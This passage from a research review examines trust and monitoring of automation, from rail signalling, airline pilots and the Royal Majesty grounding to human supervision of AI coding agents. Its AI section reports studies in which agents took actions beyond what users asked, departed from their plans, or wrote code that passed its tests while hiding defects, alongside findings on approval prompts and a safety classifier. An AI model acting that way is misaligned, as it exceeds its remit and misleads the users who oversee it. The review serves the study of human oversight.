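Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate Automation of Rail Signalling Systems*, explains that ARS downloads the timetable every day and sets the route ahead of each train that enters its area. If two trains need the same track at the same time, ARS estimates the delay each choice would cause, allowing for the trains' priority and how late they already are. It then sets the route that should cause the least delay.

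Separate interlocking equipment stops both ARS and the signaller from setting conflicting routes. A bad decision by ARS is therefore more likely to delay trains than to cause a collision, which limits how much its decisions need to be checked.

ARS carries out each decision as soon as it makes it, so it can't show signallers what it is about to do. They have to predict its behaviour from experience, and they can overrule it in several ways:

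- They can take one train out of ARS, set its routes by hand and put it back later.
- They can place an electronic reminder on a signal, which stops ARS from setting any route to or from that signal.
- They can disable ARS on a section of track, or set a route before ARS does.
- They can switch it off completely.

Reminders are meant to protect blocked track, but signallers often use them just to hold ARS back. According to Balfe and colleagues, signallers often make small interventions but rarely switch ARS off except in extreme disruption.

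### Opinions of normal and disrupted running

For their 2018 study, Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Three happened to be observed twice, for a total of 24 observations. Each observation lasted 90 minutes, and an observer noted the signaller's activity every five seconds. The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Balfe's thesis gives the average ratings.

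| Statement about ARS | Average rating |
|---|---|
| It performs well in normal running | 4.57 |
| I understand how it works | 4.10 |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | 3.10 |
| I trust it | 2.90 |
| It signals trains as competently as a signaller | 2.29 |
| It performs well in disrupted running | 1.67 |

All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, and the average implies that 12 of the 21 strongly agreed. Most strongly disagreed that it performs well under disruption. Their average ratings for the two conditions differed by almost three points out of a possible four, a gap that the nearly neutral rating for overall trust doesn't show.

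The study did not measure how often ARS made good decisions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the signallers were right. In Balfe's interviews at their workstations, signallers also described the system's competence as poor, particularly during disruption. They mentioned problems with programming and planning data too, so some of the apparent incompetence may have come from the information ARS was given.

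### Who monitors and who intervenes

On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 22% on things unrelated to signalling and 9% intervening. Planning and phone calls took up most of the rest. The share of time spent monitoring ranged from 16% to 73% between individuals. No one left the workstation for three minutes or more.

Balfe and colleagues expected signallers who trusted ARS less to monitor it more, as participants had in several laboratory studies. To allow for differences in traffic, they compared each signaller with the others observed at the same workstation. They then compared the questionnaire answers of signallers who did a lot of each activity with those of signallers who did little.

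The high and low monitoring groups did not differ significantly on any statement. But signallers who intervened less were more likely to trust ARS, understand how it worked and why it made its decisions, and believe they could rely on it. They were also less likely to call it unpredictable. Ratings of its competence did not differ between the groups. Balfe and colleagues therefore suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems.

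However, the study is weak evidence against a role for competence. The rating for normal running could hardly distinguish signallers who intervened often from those who didn't, because everyone chose 4 or 5. Their views of disrupted running had little chance to affect their behaviour, because there was almost no disruption. Thirteen of the 24 observations were entirely smooth, and eight had minor problems with little or no effect. The other three had larger problems, but none was part of the comparison between groups.

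The comparison was also small, with only eight of the 19 signallers in the low monitoring group and six in the high one. With groups of that size, the average ratings would have to differ by more than one and a half standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and monitoring.

Some of the positive results may be due to chance. Comparing two groups on 19 statements for three activities takes 57 tests, and about three of those would reach significance by chance even if trust were unrelated to behaviour. The researchers found nine. That is more than chance would usually produce if the tests were independent, but a signaller who likes ARS will probably rate it well on many statements, so chance results would tend to come in clusters. None of the nine would remain significant after a standard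 correction for 57 tests. They are more believable because they all point in the direction the researchers expected.

Two of the nine concerned quiet time, the periods when signallers were doing something unrelated to their work. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure themselves. Those with a lot of quiet time also generally monitored less, which hints at the relationship that the direct comparison did not show.

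Balfe and colleagues attribute the differences in monitoring and intervention mainly to individual signallers, since each workstation had nearly the same traffic every day. The repeat observations only partly support this. One signaller behaved almost identically on two different workstations. Another behaved very differently on two visits to the same workstation, especially in how much he intervened, though it was running smoothly both times. If a signaller's behaviour can vary that much between days, a single 90-minute observation is a poor guide to their habits.

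The coding also added some error. When two observers coded the same session, they agreed on 65% to 67% of the five-second intervals in three sessions and on 80% in a fourth. Random disagreements like these make real relationships harder to find.

The link with understanding, if it is real, could have more than one explanation. Signallers who can predict what ARS will do may not need to intervene just in case. They may also intervene earlier, when one action can prevent a problem that would take a colleague several actions to fix later. In that case they would spend less time intervening without relying on ARS any more than their colleagues do.

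### Closing a platform in the simulator

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson's *Impact of Automation* (2015) reports an experiment that did include disruption. Six experienced signallers from a London signal box each ran the same half hour of the timetable three times in a simulator. They used ARS in one run and set every route by hand in another. In the third, they used a simpler form of automation that sent trains along preset paths. Halfway through each run, an experimenter announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

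The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored their performance against the timetable.

| | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Preset paths | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

ARS kept workload lowest throughout, but workload also rose most steeply under ARS when the platform closed. Signallers scored highest on average with ARS, though two of the six did better with preset paths. Each run had only one score, so the experiment can't show how much ARS helped performance during the disruption itself.

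With ARS, the signallers sat back and watched the screens for an average of about six minutes in each 15-minute half, compared with less than half a minute when they set routes by hand. After the platform closed, they sat back much less and spent more time sitting up and monitoring actively, about as much as in the other two conditions. They also used reminders roughly five to seven times as much with ARS as in the other conditions, mostly to control what ARS did.

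This behaviour is consistent with people thinking ARS was good at routine work and bad at disruption, but the experiment did not measure their opinions. They may also have paid more attention during the disruption because they had to route trains around the closed platform themselves, which is hard to do without looking closely at the screen. The disruption also always came second, because its effects would have carried over into any normal running that followed.

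The experiment shows that a few experienced operators paid closer attention once they had been told when conditions became unusual and where the problem was. It did not test whether they would have noticed an unannounced fault while sitting back. Balfe also recorded the signallers' eye movements in the simulator to study their monitoring strategies, but the 2015 article relies on posture, which can't distinguish a signaller studying a junction from one staring past it.

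### What airline pilots say they check

In *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots* (2010), Hemant Bhana studied monitoring by asking 273 pilots at a major US airline, about 4.5% of its total, how often they deliberately make particular checks. Bhana based the questions on mistakes described in 562 incident reports that airline crews had filed with a voluntary NASA scheme over ten years.

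Bhana gives the answers to each question in a 2010 article for AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. The table shows the share of pilots who said they made a check at least 86% of the time.

| What the pilot checks | Share of pilots |
|---|---|
| The programmed route matches the flight plan or clearance | 89% |
| The automation is in the right mode during a manoeuvre | 76% |
| The aircraft has levelled off at the assigned altitude | 67% |
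| The automation's mode after reprogramming, such as for a new runway | 54% |
| The aircraft's course on certain departures, using raw navigation data or mental arithmetic | 21% |
| The automation's mode after an interruption | 20% |

The same group of pilots makes one check much more often than another, which a pilot's general opinion of the automation can't explain. Bhana attributes the difference to the airline's manual, which instructed both pilots to verify the route independently and, in bold type, to be aware of the automation's mode in all phases of flight. The manual contained very little about checking the mode after an interruption, and its guidance on using raw navigation data was complicated and conditional.

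This is plausible, but the checks differ in other ways. An interruption can make a pilot forget a check they intended to make, even if the manual requires it. Comparing a course with raw data also takes more effort than reading a mode off a display. Comparing airlines with different manuals would give better evidence, but Bhana surveyed only one airline.

Pilots may also have reported what they were supposed to do rather than what they did. Bhana tried to limit this by promising anonymity and asking about deliberate actions, but one respondent whose job included evaluating other pilots wrote that most of the pilots they flew with did not back up the automation with raw data. Bhana's 5.8% margin of error is valid only for a random sample, and these pilots volunteered after seeing a poster or an email.

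### Distrusting particular functions

Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, collects comments that the same pilots wrote about automation. Like the signallers, some of them distrusted it in particular circumstances. Several watched it most closely when it changed modes, because they had found that errors were common then. One treated it "like a bad copilot" during these changes. Another assumed it would fail whenever it was supposed to level off at a chosen altitude.

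These pilots said they monitored the automation more closely on the specific tasks where they thought it was less competent and expected trouble. But they were volunteering explanations of their own behaviour, and it is unclear from the comments how many of their colleagues felt the same way. Some pilots gave reasons that had little to do with the automation's competence. One said that fear of punishment by the aviation regulator made people pay more attention to detail.

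Boredom may matter as well. Pilots who said they were more bored on most flights also reported more complacent habits. The correlation was 0.31, so reported boredom accounts for about 9% of the variation in reported complacency. Both measures come from the same questionnaire, so the correlation may simply reflect differences in how frank pilots are about their failings.

In the same survey, about 85% of pilots said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and 69% were very confident that they could take over in any weather if the automation misbehaved. Yet confidence didn't always lead them to take over. Only 15% said they almost always turned the automation off to catch up when they had fallen behind the aircraft with the autopilot on, and 13% said they rarely or never did. Bhana did not collect trust ratings that could be compared with these self-confidence ratings, so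 the survey can't be used to test Lee and Moray's model.

Some pilots said they switched the autopilot off because they were too busy, although in the laboratory a heavy workload can be a reason to hand a task over to automation. A pilot who has to reprogram a flight computer during an approach may find it easier to fly the aircraft by hand. The effect of workload on the choice of manual control therefore depends partly on how much work the automation itself creates.

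### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Unlike the signallers and pilots in the studies, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* faced a hidden failure. On 10 June 1995, while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

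The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes an autopilot that steered by position data from a GPS receiver. Judging by the ship's automatic log, the receiver stopped using satellite data about an hour after departure. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed. Wind and currents can carry a ship away from its estimated position, and nobody corrected the estimate for the next 33 hours.

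The receiver gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total, then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot did not detect that the position data were invalid, because its manufacturer had expected a GPS receiver to signal a failure differently.

As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now using dead reckoning too, so the two estimates could drift away from the true position together.

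The officers continued to monitor the ship's position, plotting it on a chart every hour, and the captain repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge to ask about progress. On his visits he looked at the chart and at a map on the radar display, both of which used positions from the GPS receiver. A researcher who counted how often the crew checked the ship's position might have thought them conscientious, but they needed to check it against a source other than the GPS receiver.

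The ship's officers had the means to check the GPS. The bridge had a separate receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and after the grounding it showed the ship's position correctly. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, said that he did not normally use it to verify the GPS. The ship also had a depth alarm, which officers usually set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Investigators found it set to zero, a setting normally used in port.

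Lookouts also reported a yellow light to the second officer, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He also told the captain that he had seen a buoy marking the shipping lane when he hadn't. He treated the GPS as better evidence of the ship's position than the missing buoy, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

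The officers had seen several brief episodes in which the GPS gave unreliable positions, though these had become less of a problem after the company moved the antenna earlier that year. In those episodes the radar map jumped about, and the autopilot's position alarm usually went off. The crew may therefore have come to believe that they would know if the GPS failed. That belief was reasonable for the faults they had seen, but during this failure the map looked normal.

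### What an accident report can prove

The NTSB concluded that the officers' overreliance on automation was part of the probable cause. It also blamed inadequate training, deficiencies in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

A report like this can prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. The equipment logs and the ship's grounding on a shoal are strong evidence that trained officers followed a false position for more than a day, with a working backup on the bridge. An experimenter could hardly reproduce the long voyage and the real danger. The report also describes how several safeguards failed at once, in more detail than most experiments provide.

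Accident reports can't show how often trust in automation leads to accidents. Other crews may have trusted their GPS just as much and arrived safely because it kept working. Some may have had the same fault and caught it. Neither group would appear in an accident report, and without data on both, there is no way to calculate how much more dangerous a trusting crew is.

No one measured what the officers thought of the GPS before the accident. Investigators had to infer it from what the officers did and what they said afterwards, when they had reason to defend themselves and might misremember. For example, the chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles by 10.25 pm, after more than a day of drifting. He may have misread an instrument, remembered an earlier comparison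 or not made one at all.

The report also can't show how much the officers' trust contributed, as opposed to everything else that went wrong. If someone had connected the external alarm, the officers might well have found the fault on the first afternoon, even if they had trusted the GPS just as much.

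## People supervising AI agents

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept checking their position against displays that depended on the same GPS receiver. Programmers can make a similar mistake by accepting an AI agent's own tests as proof that its code works. Much of the recent evidence on supervising AI agents comes from programming, because companies can log what users approve and researchers can plant errors in the code.

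A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. If a programmer asks for a refund button, the agent searches the project for the relevant files, changes them, runs some tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. Each request by the model to run a command or edit a file is a tool call. The user can supervise this work in several ways:

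- They can approve or refuse each tool call before it happens.
- They can approve all tool calls in advance, or only certain kinds, and let the agent run.
- They can interrupt the agent while it is working and correct it.
- They can take over and write the code by hand.

An approval prompt stops the agent until the user responds, whereas an autopilot in cruise doesn't require a decision from the pilot. However, the user can still press a key without reading the command.

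Many agents also have a plan mode, in which they read the code and propose a plan before changing anything. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use these plans. The practitioners distinguished between routine and unusual work, often giving small changes straight to the agent and planning more for large features and unfamiliar systems.

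However, six of the ten said they skimmed the plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often did so because they could undo the changes or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the finished code line by line, so a researcher who recorded only the plan review would have thought this person careless.

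Reading an agent's plan is not enough to supervise it. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they were told to follow. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

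### From approving to interrupting

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

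Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in if something goes wrong. If so, experienced users rely on the agent more but don't necessarily monitor it less.

This is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how closely people watch the agent. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more often even if they watched less closely.

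Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or corrections rose with experience only from about 1.6% to 2.9% of turns.

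Selection could explain some of the increase in automatic approval. The records cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use. Suppose one new user in five always turns on automatic approval and the others never do. If those who turn it on are three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 43% of the people who get that far, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

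The tasks may have changed too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder work, which would need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at that time, so some new users may have approved actions manually only because they had not changed the setting. Anthropic thinks the gradual shift suggests that trust built up steadily, but the records contain no ratings of trust or perceived competence.

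Anthropic also examined tool calls by agents that other companies had built with its models. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This looks like the opposite of what Felder and colleagues' interviewees described.

The two findings are compatible because a complex task contains many more tool calls. If a small edit takes three calls and building a compiler takes 3,000, a user involved in two thirds of the compiler's calls supervises 2,000, while a user who approves every call for the edit supervises three. Users might also concentrate on the plan and the finished program, since approving thousands of steps is impractical. The percentages are rough because Anthropic had its model Claude judge both complexity and human involvement, and found that Claude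 sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action on long tasks, and proposes relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. As with other automation, a clean record on routine jobs such as small edits would not justify relaxing the requirements for unusual jobs.

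### Following the same reviewers over time

Selection is less of a problem if researchers follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project.

The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About half of the reviewers approved more often, and 28% approved less often. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of code written by humans in the same projects fell over the same period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the change.

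Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than a sensible growth in trust does, because sensible reviewers would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. This argument is weak because, under the rule for when a check is worth the effort, reviewers should inspect code less closely as its error rate falls. Better code also gives even careful reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

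*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds the same gradual rise in approvals among 400 repeat reviewers, but no decline on four measures of how they worded their comments. Its approval rates match Yu and colleagues' averages per reviewer, so it probably doesn't confirm their finding independently. It does suggest that reviewers wrote fewer comments but that the comments didn't become more perfunctory.

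### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action. In the new default, called auto mode, a separate AI classifier reviews tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many users click through reflexively.

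The approval rate alone can't show whether a user is reviewing an agent's requests carefully. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 actions, of which 30 are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 will approve 97% of the requests. So will a careless user who refuses 30 at random, but that user will stop only about one of the bad actions. If fewer than 3% of the requests are bad, a careful user should approve more than 97%.

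Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, but plans may also need changing more often. A user may also reject a plan to ask for a revision, without thinking that the agent made a mistake.

To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

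This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The decline during sessions is also ambiguous unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, because the people who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been those who clicked fastest.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It was making automatic approval the default, and promoted auto mode as a way for agents to work longer without interruption and customers to get more done. Anthropic also reports that serious harm the user had not explicitly requested was more common in manually approved sessions (6.3%) than in auto mode sessions (2.4%). However, these were all sessions its safety systems had flagged, and Anthropic did not randomly assign people to the two modes.

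A study from outside the company, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), is more favourable to human approval. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for categories such as spending money and deleting things.

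Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% for the AI reviewer and 40% for people who set rules. The rules did little because people mostly set them to "ask me" and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

People may have done so much better here than in Anthropic's test because nearly two in five actions were bad, rather than one per session. The low-prevalence effect would predict this. The tasks also involved familiar activities, such as emails and purchases, and participants had practised judging examples. Neither study measured how competent people thought the agent was, so the results don't show whether a high opinion of it caused people to miss bad actions.

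### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how carefully people check an agent's finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when they were confident in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

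Some interviewees had decided not to check, while others noticed only afterwards that they hadn't. One realised this after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers asked specifically about such lapses, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The main experiment had 36 participants who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third. The order varied between participants.

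Participants had to run a set of basic tests before handing in their work. Code with a silent defect passed these tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. For example, one program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained what was wrong. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee that the code was correct.

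Participants readily recognised the visible failures, as expected, since they could not move on until the tests passed. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Nothing prompted them to look more closely at these defects, as with the unannounced events that Skitka's students missed in simulated flights.

In 65 of the 71 cases, however, participants did some checking beyond the required tests. They might rerun the example in the instructions, or ask the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily reveal the missing refunds, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

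| Participants who | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Participants did as much extra checking in the second round as in the first, but the quality of their checks improved. Before the second round, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Learning that the agent could be wrong without failing a test may have helped, although practice could also explain the improvement. In five cases over the two rounds, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much like the students in Manzey and colleagues' study who looked at the right readings without taking them in.

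Participants were often confident in code that was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for tasks where they fixed the defect and 3.49 for the others. They also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time may have gone into the fix itself.

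The confidence ratings were for the final code, so they don't measure the agent's perceived competence. Someone may be confident in the code because they think the agent is competent or because they trust their own checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

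Participants in the coding experiment wore eye-tracking glasses, but their gaze was not a reliable sign of whether they would fix a defect. Across all participants, their eyes paused less often when they succeeded (147 times per minute) than when they failed (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and not the other, their eyes paused about seven more times per minute on the task where they succeeded.

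Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed two of 12 silent defects (17%), the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced programmers fixed eight of 14 (57%). These differences are large, but the beginner and advanced groups were very small. Skilled programmers may be better at predicting what could go wrong, as well as at reading the code.

Experience with AI agents did not predict success. This result does not support the idea that heavy users become better at knowing when to step in, but a sample of 36 people is too small to rule it out.

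Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. But they fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure. If the failure had briefly increased their attention, the rate should then have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The 9% figure comes from only six people, so chance or harder tasks may explain it better than fading attention.

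The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, a far worse record than that of most automation in earlier experiments. People supervising a better agent would have less reason to look for defects and might miss more of them. But one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, and people may check more carefully at work.

### Confidence in AI for a particular task

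In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The respondents gave 936 examples of how they had used it. For each example, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves and that they could evaluate the AI's output. They also said whether they had thought critically during the task, which could include setting clear goals, improving their instructions or checking the answer.

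Respondents reported critical thinking in about 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it for tasks where they had more confidence in AI. In a logistic regression, each extra point of confidence was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (coefficient −0.69), which is equivalent to a drop from a 59% chance to about 42%. Respondents were more likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in their own ability, and also when they had more confidence in their ability to evaluate the output.

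General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once these task ratings were in the statistical model (coefficient −0.01). People may adjust their thinking to how well they expect AI to do a particular task rather than to their opinion of AI as a whole. One respondent, who had asked for help making a passage sound professional, wrote, "I knew ChatGPT could do it without difficulty". But Lee and colleagues note that the task ratings may account for any effect of general trust, so the result doesn't show that general trust is unimportant.

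The survey can't show that confidence in AI reduced critical thinking. People may give AI their simplest tasks, where they expect it to succeed and have little need to think. Many respondents said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial. The answers also rely on memory and mostly concern chatbots. Someone who found an error might have lowered their rating of the AI afterwards. A stronger study would record people's confidence before each task and then log what they checked.

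### Changing what people believe about the AI

Researchers can also give people the same partner but describe it differently. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) came close to this design in an experiment at Columbia University, reported in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*. Teams of three flew a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed.

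In one experiment, teams of three tried to fly through rings. Ten teams consisted of three participants. In the other 12, two participants worked with "Alice", which the researchers described as an advanced AI agent. Alice was really a trained experimenter speaking through a voice changer. Participants who flew with Alice steered more often than those in the all-human teams, and their teams got through fewer rings. Alice used the speed control about as often as human participants in that role.

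Qin and colleagues suggest that people did the extra steering to make up for what they saw as shortcomings in the AI, Alice. After the first session, people who worked with Alice did rate it as less helpful than others rated a human teammate. By the third session, that difference had nearly disappeared and trust in Alice had risen, but the extra steering continued. If a low opinion of Alice had caused the extra steering, it should have faded as that opinion improved.

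The two kinds of team also differed in more than the label. The all-human teams had a novice at the speed control, while Alice was an expert at the task. The teams took part in separate phases of the experiment, and Alice used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. An expert might vary the speed differently even with the same number of actions, leaving the others with more steering to do. Each person also had a separate control, so participants were not taking control away from Alice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about when people override an AI.

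*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) varied perceived competence more cleanly. The study randomly assigned 162 people to one of six language models and to a description that was accurate, overstated the model's competence or understated it. For instance, someone using GPT-5 might read that the model was the much older GPT-3.5. Participants then worked with the model on an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms.

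Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The difference shrank with use but did not disappear. On the acronym task, people who had read the flattering description also kept closer to the model's wording. Their submissions scored 0.32 for similarity to something the model had written, where 1 means identical text, compared with 0.17 for the other group.

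This is good evidence that believing a model is competent can make people change its work less. But the effect appeared on only one of the three tasks, and Morabito and colleagues tested many measures of behaviour without correcting for the number of tests. The descriptions did not affect the quality of the finished work. An acronym has no hidden defects, so people who kept the model's version may still have checked it.

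The same method could test whether perceived competence affects how people monitor an agent. Researchers could give programmers the same coding agent, describe it to some as stronger than it is and to others as weaker, and plant defects that raise no errors in the code it writes. They could also vary whether the description praises its routine edits or its handling of unusual inputs, to learn whether programmers focus their checks on the tasks they think it does badly.
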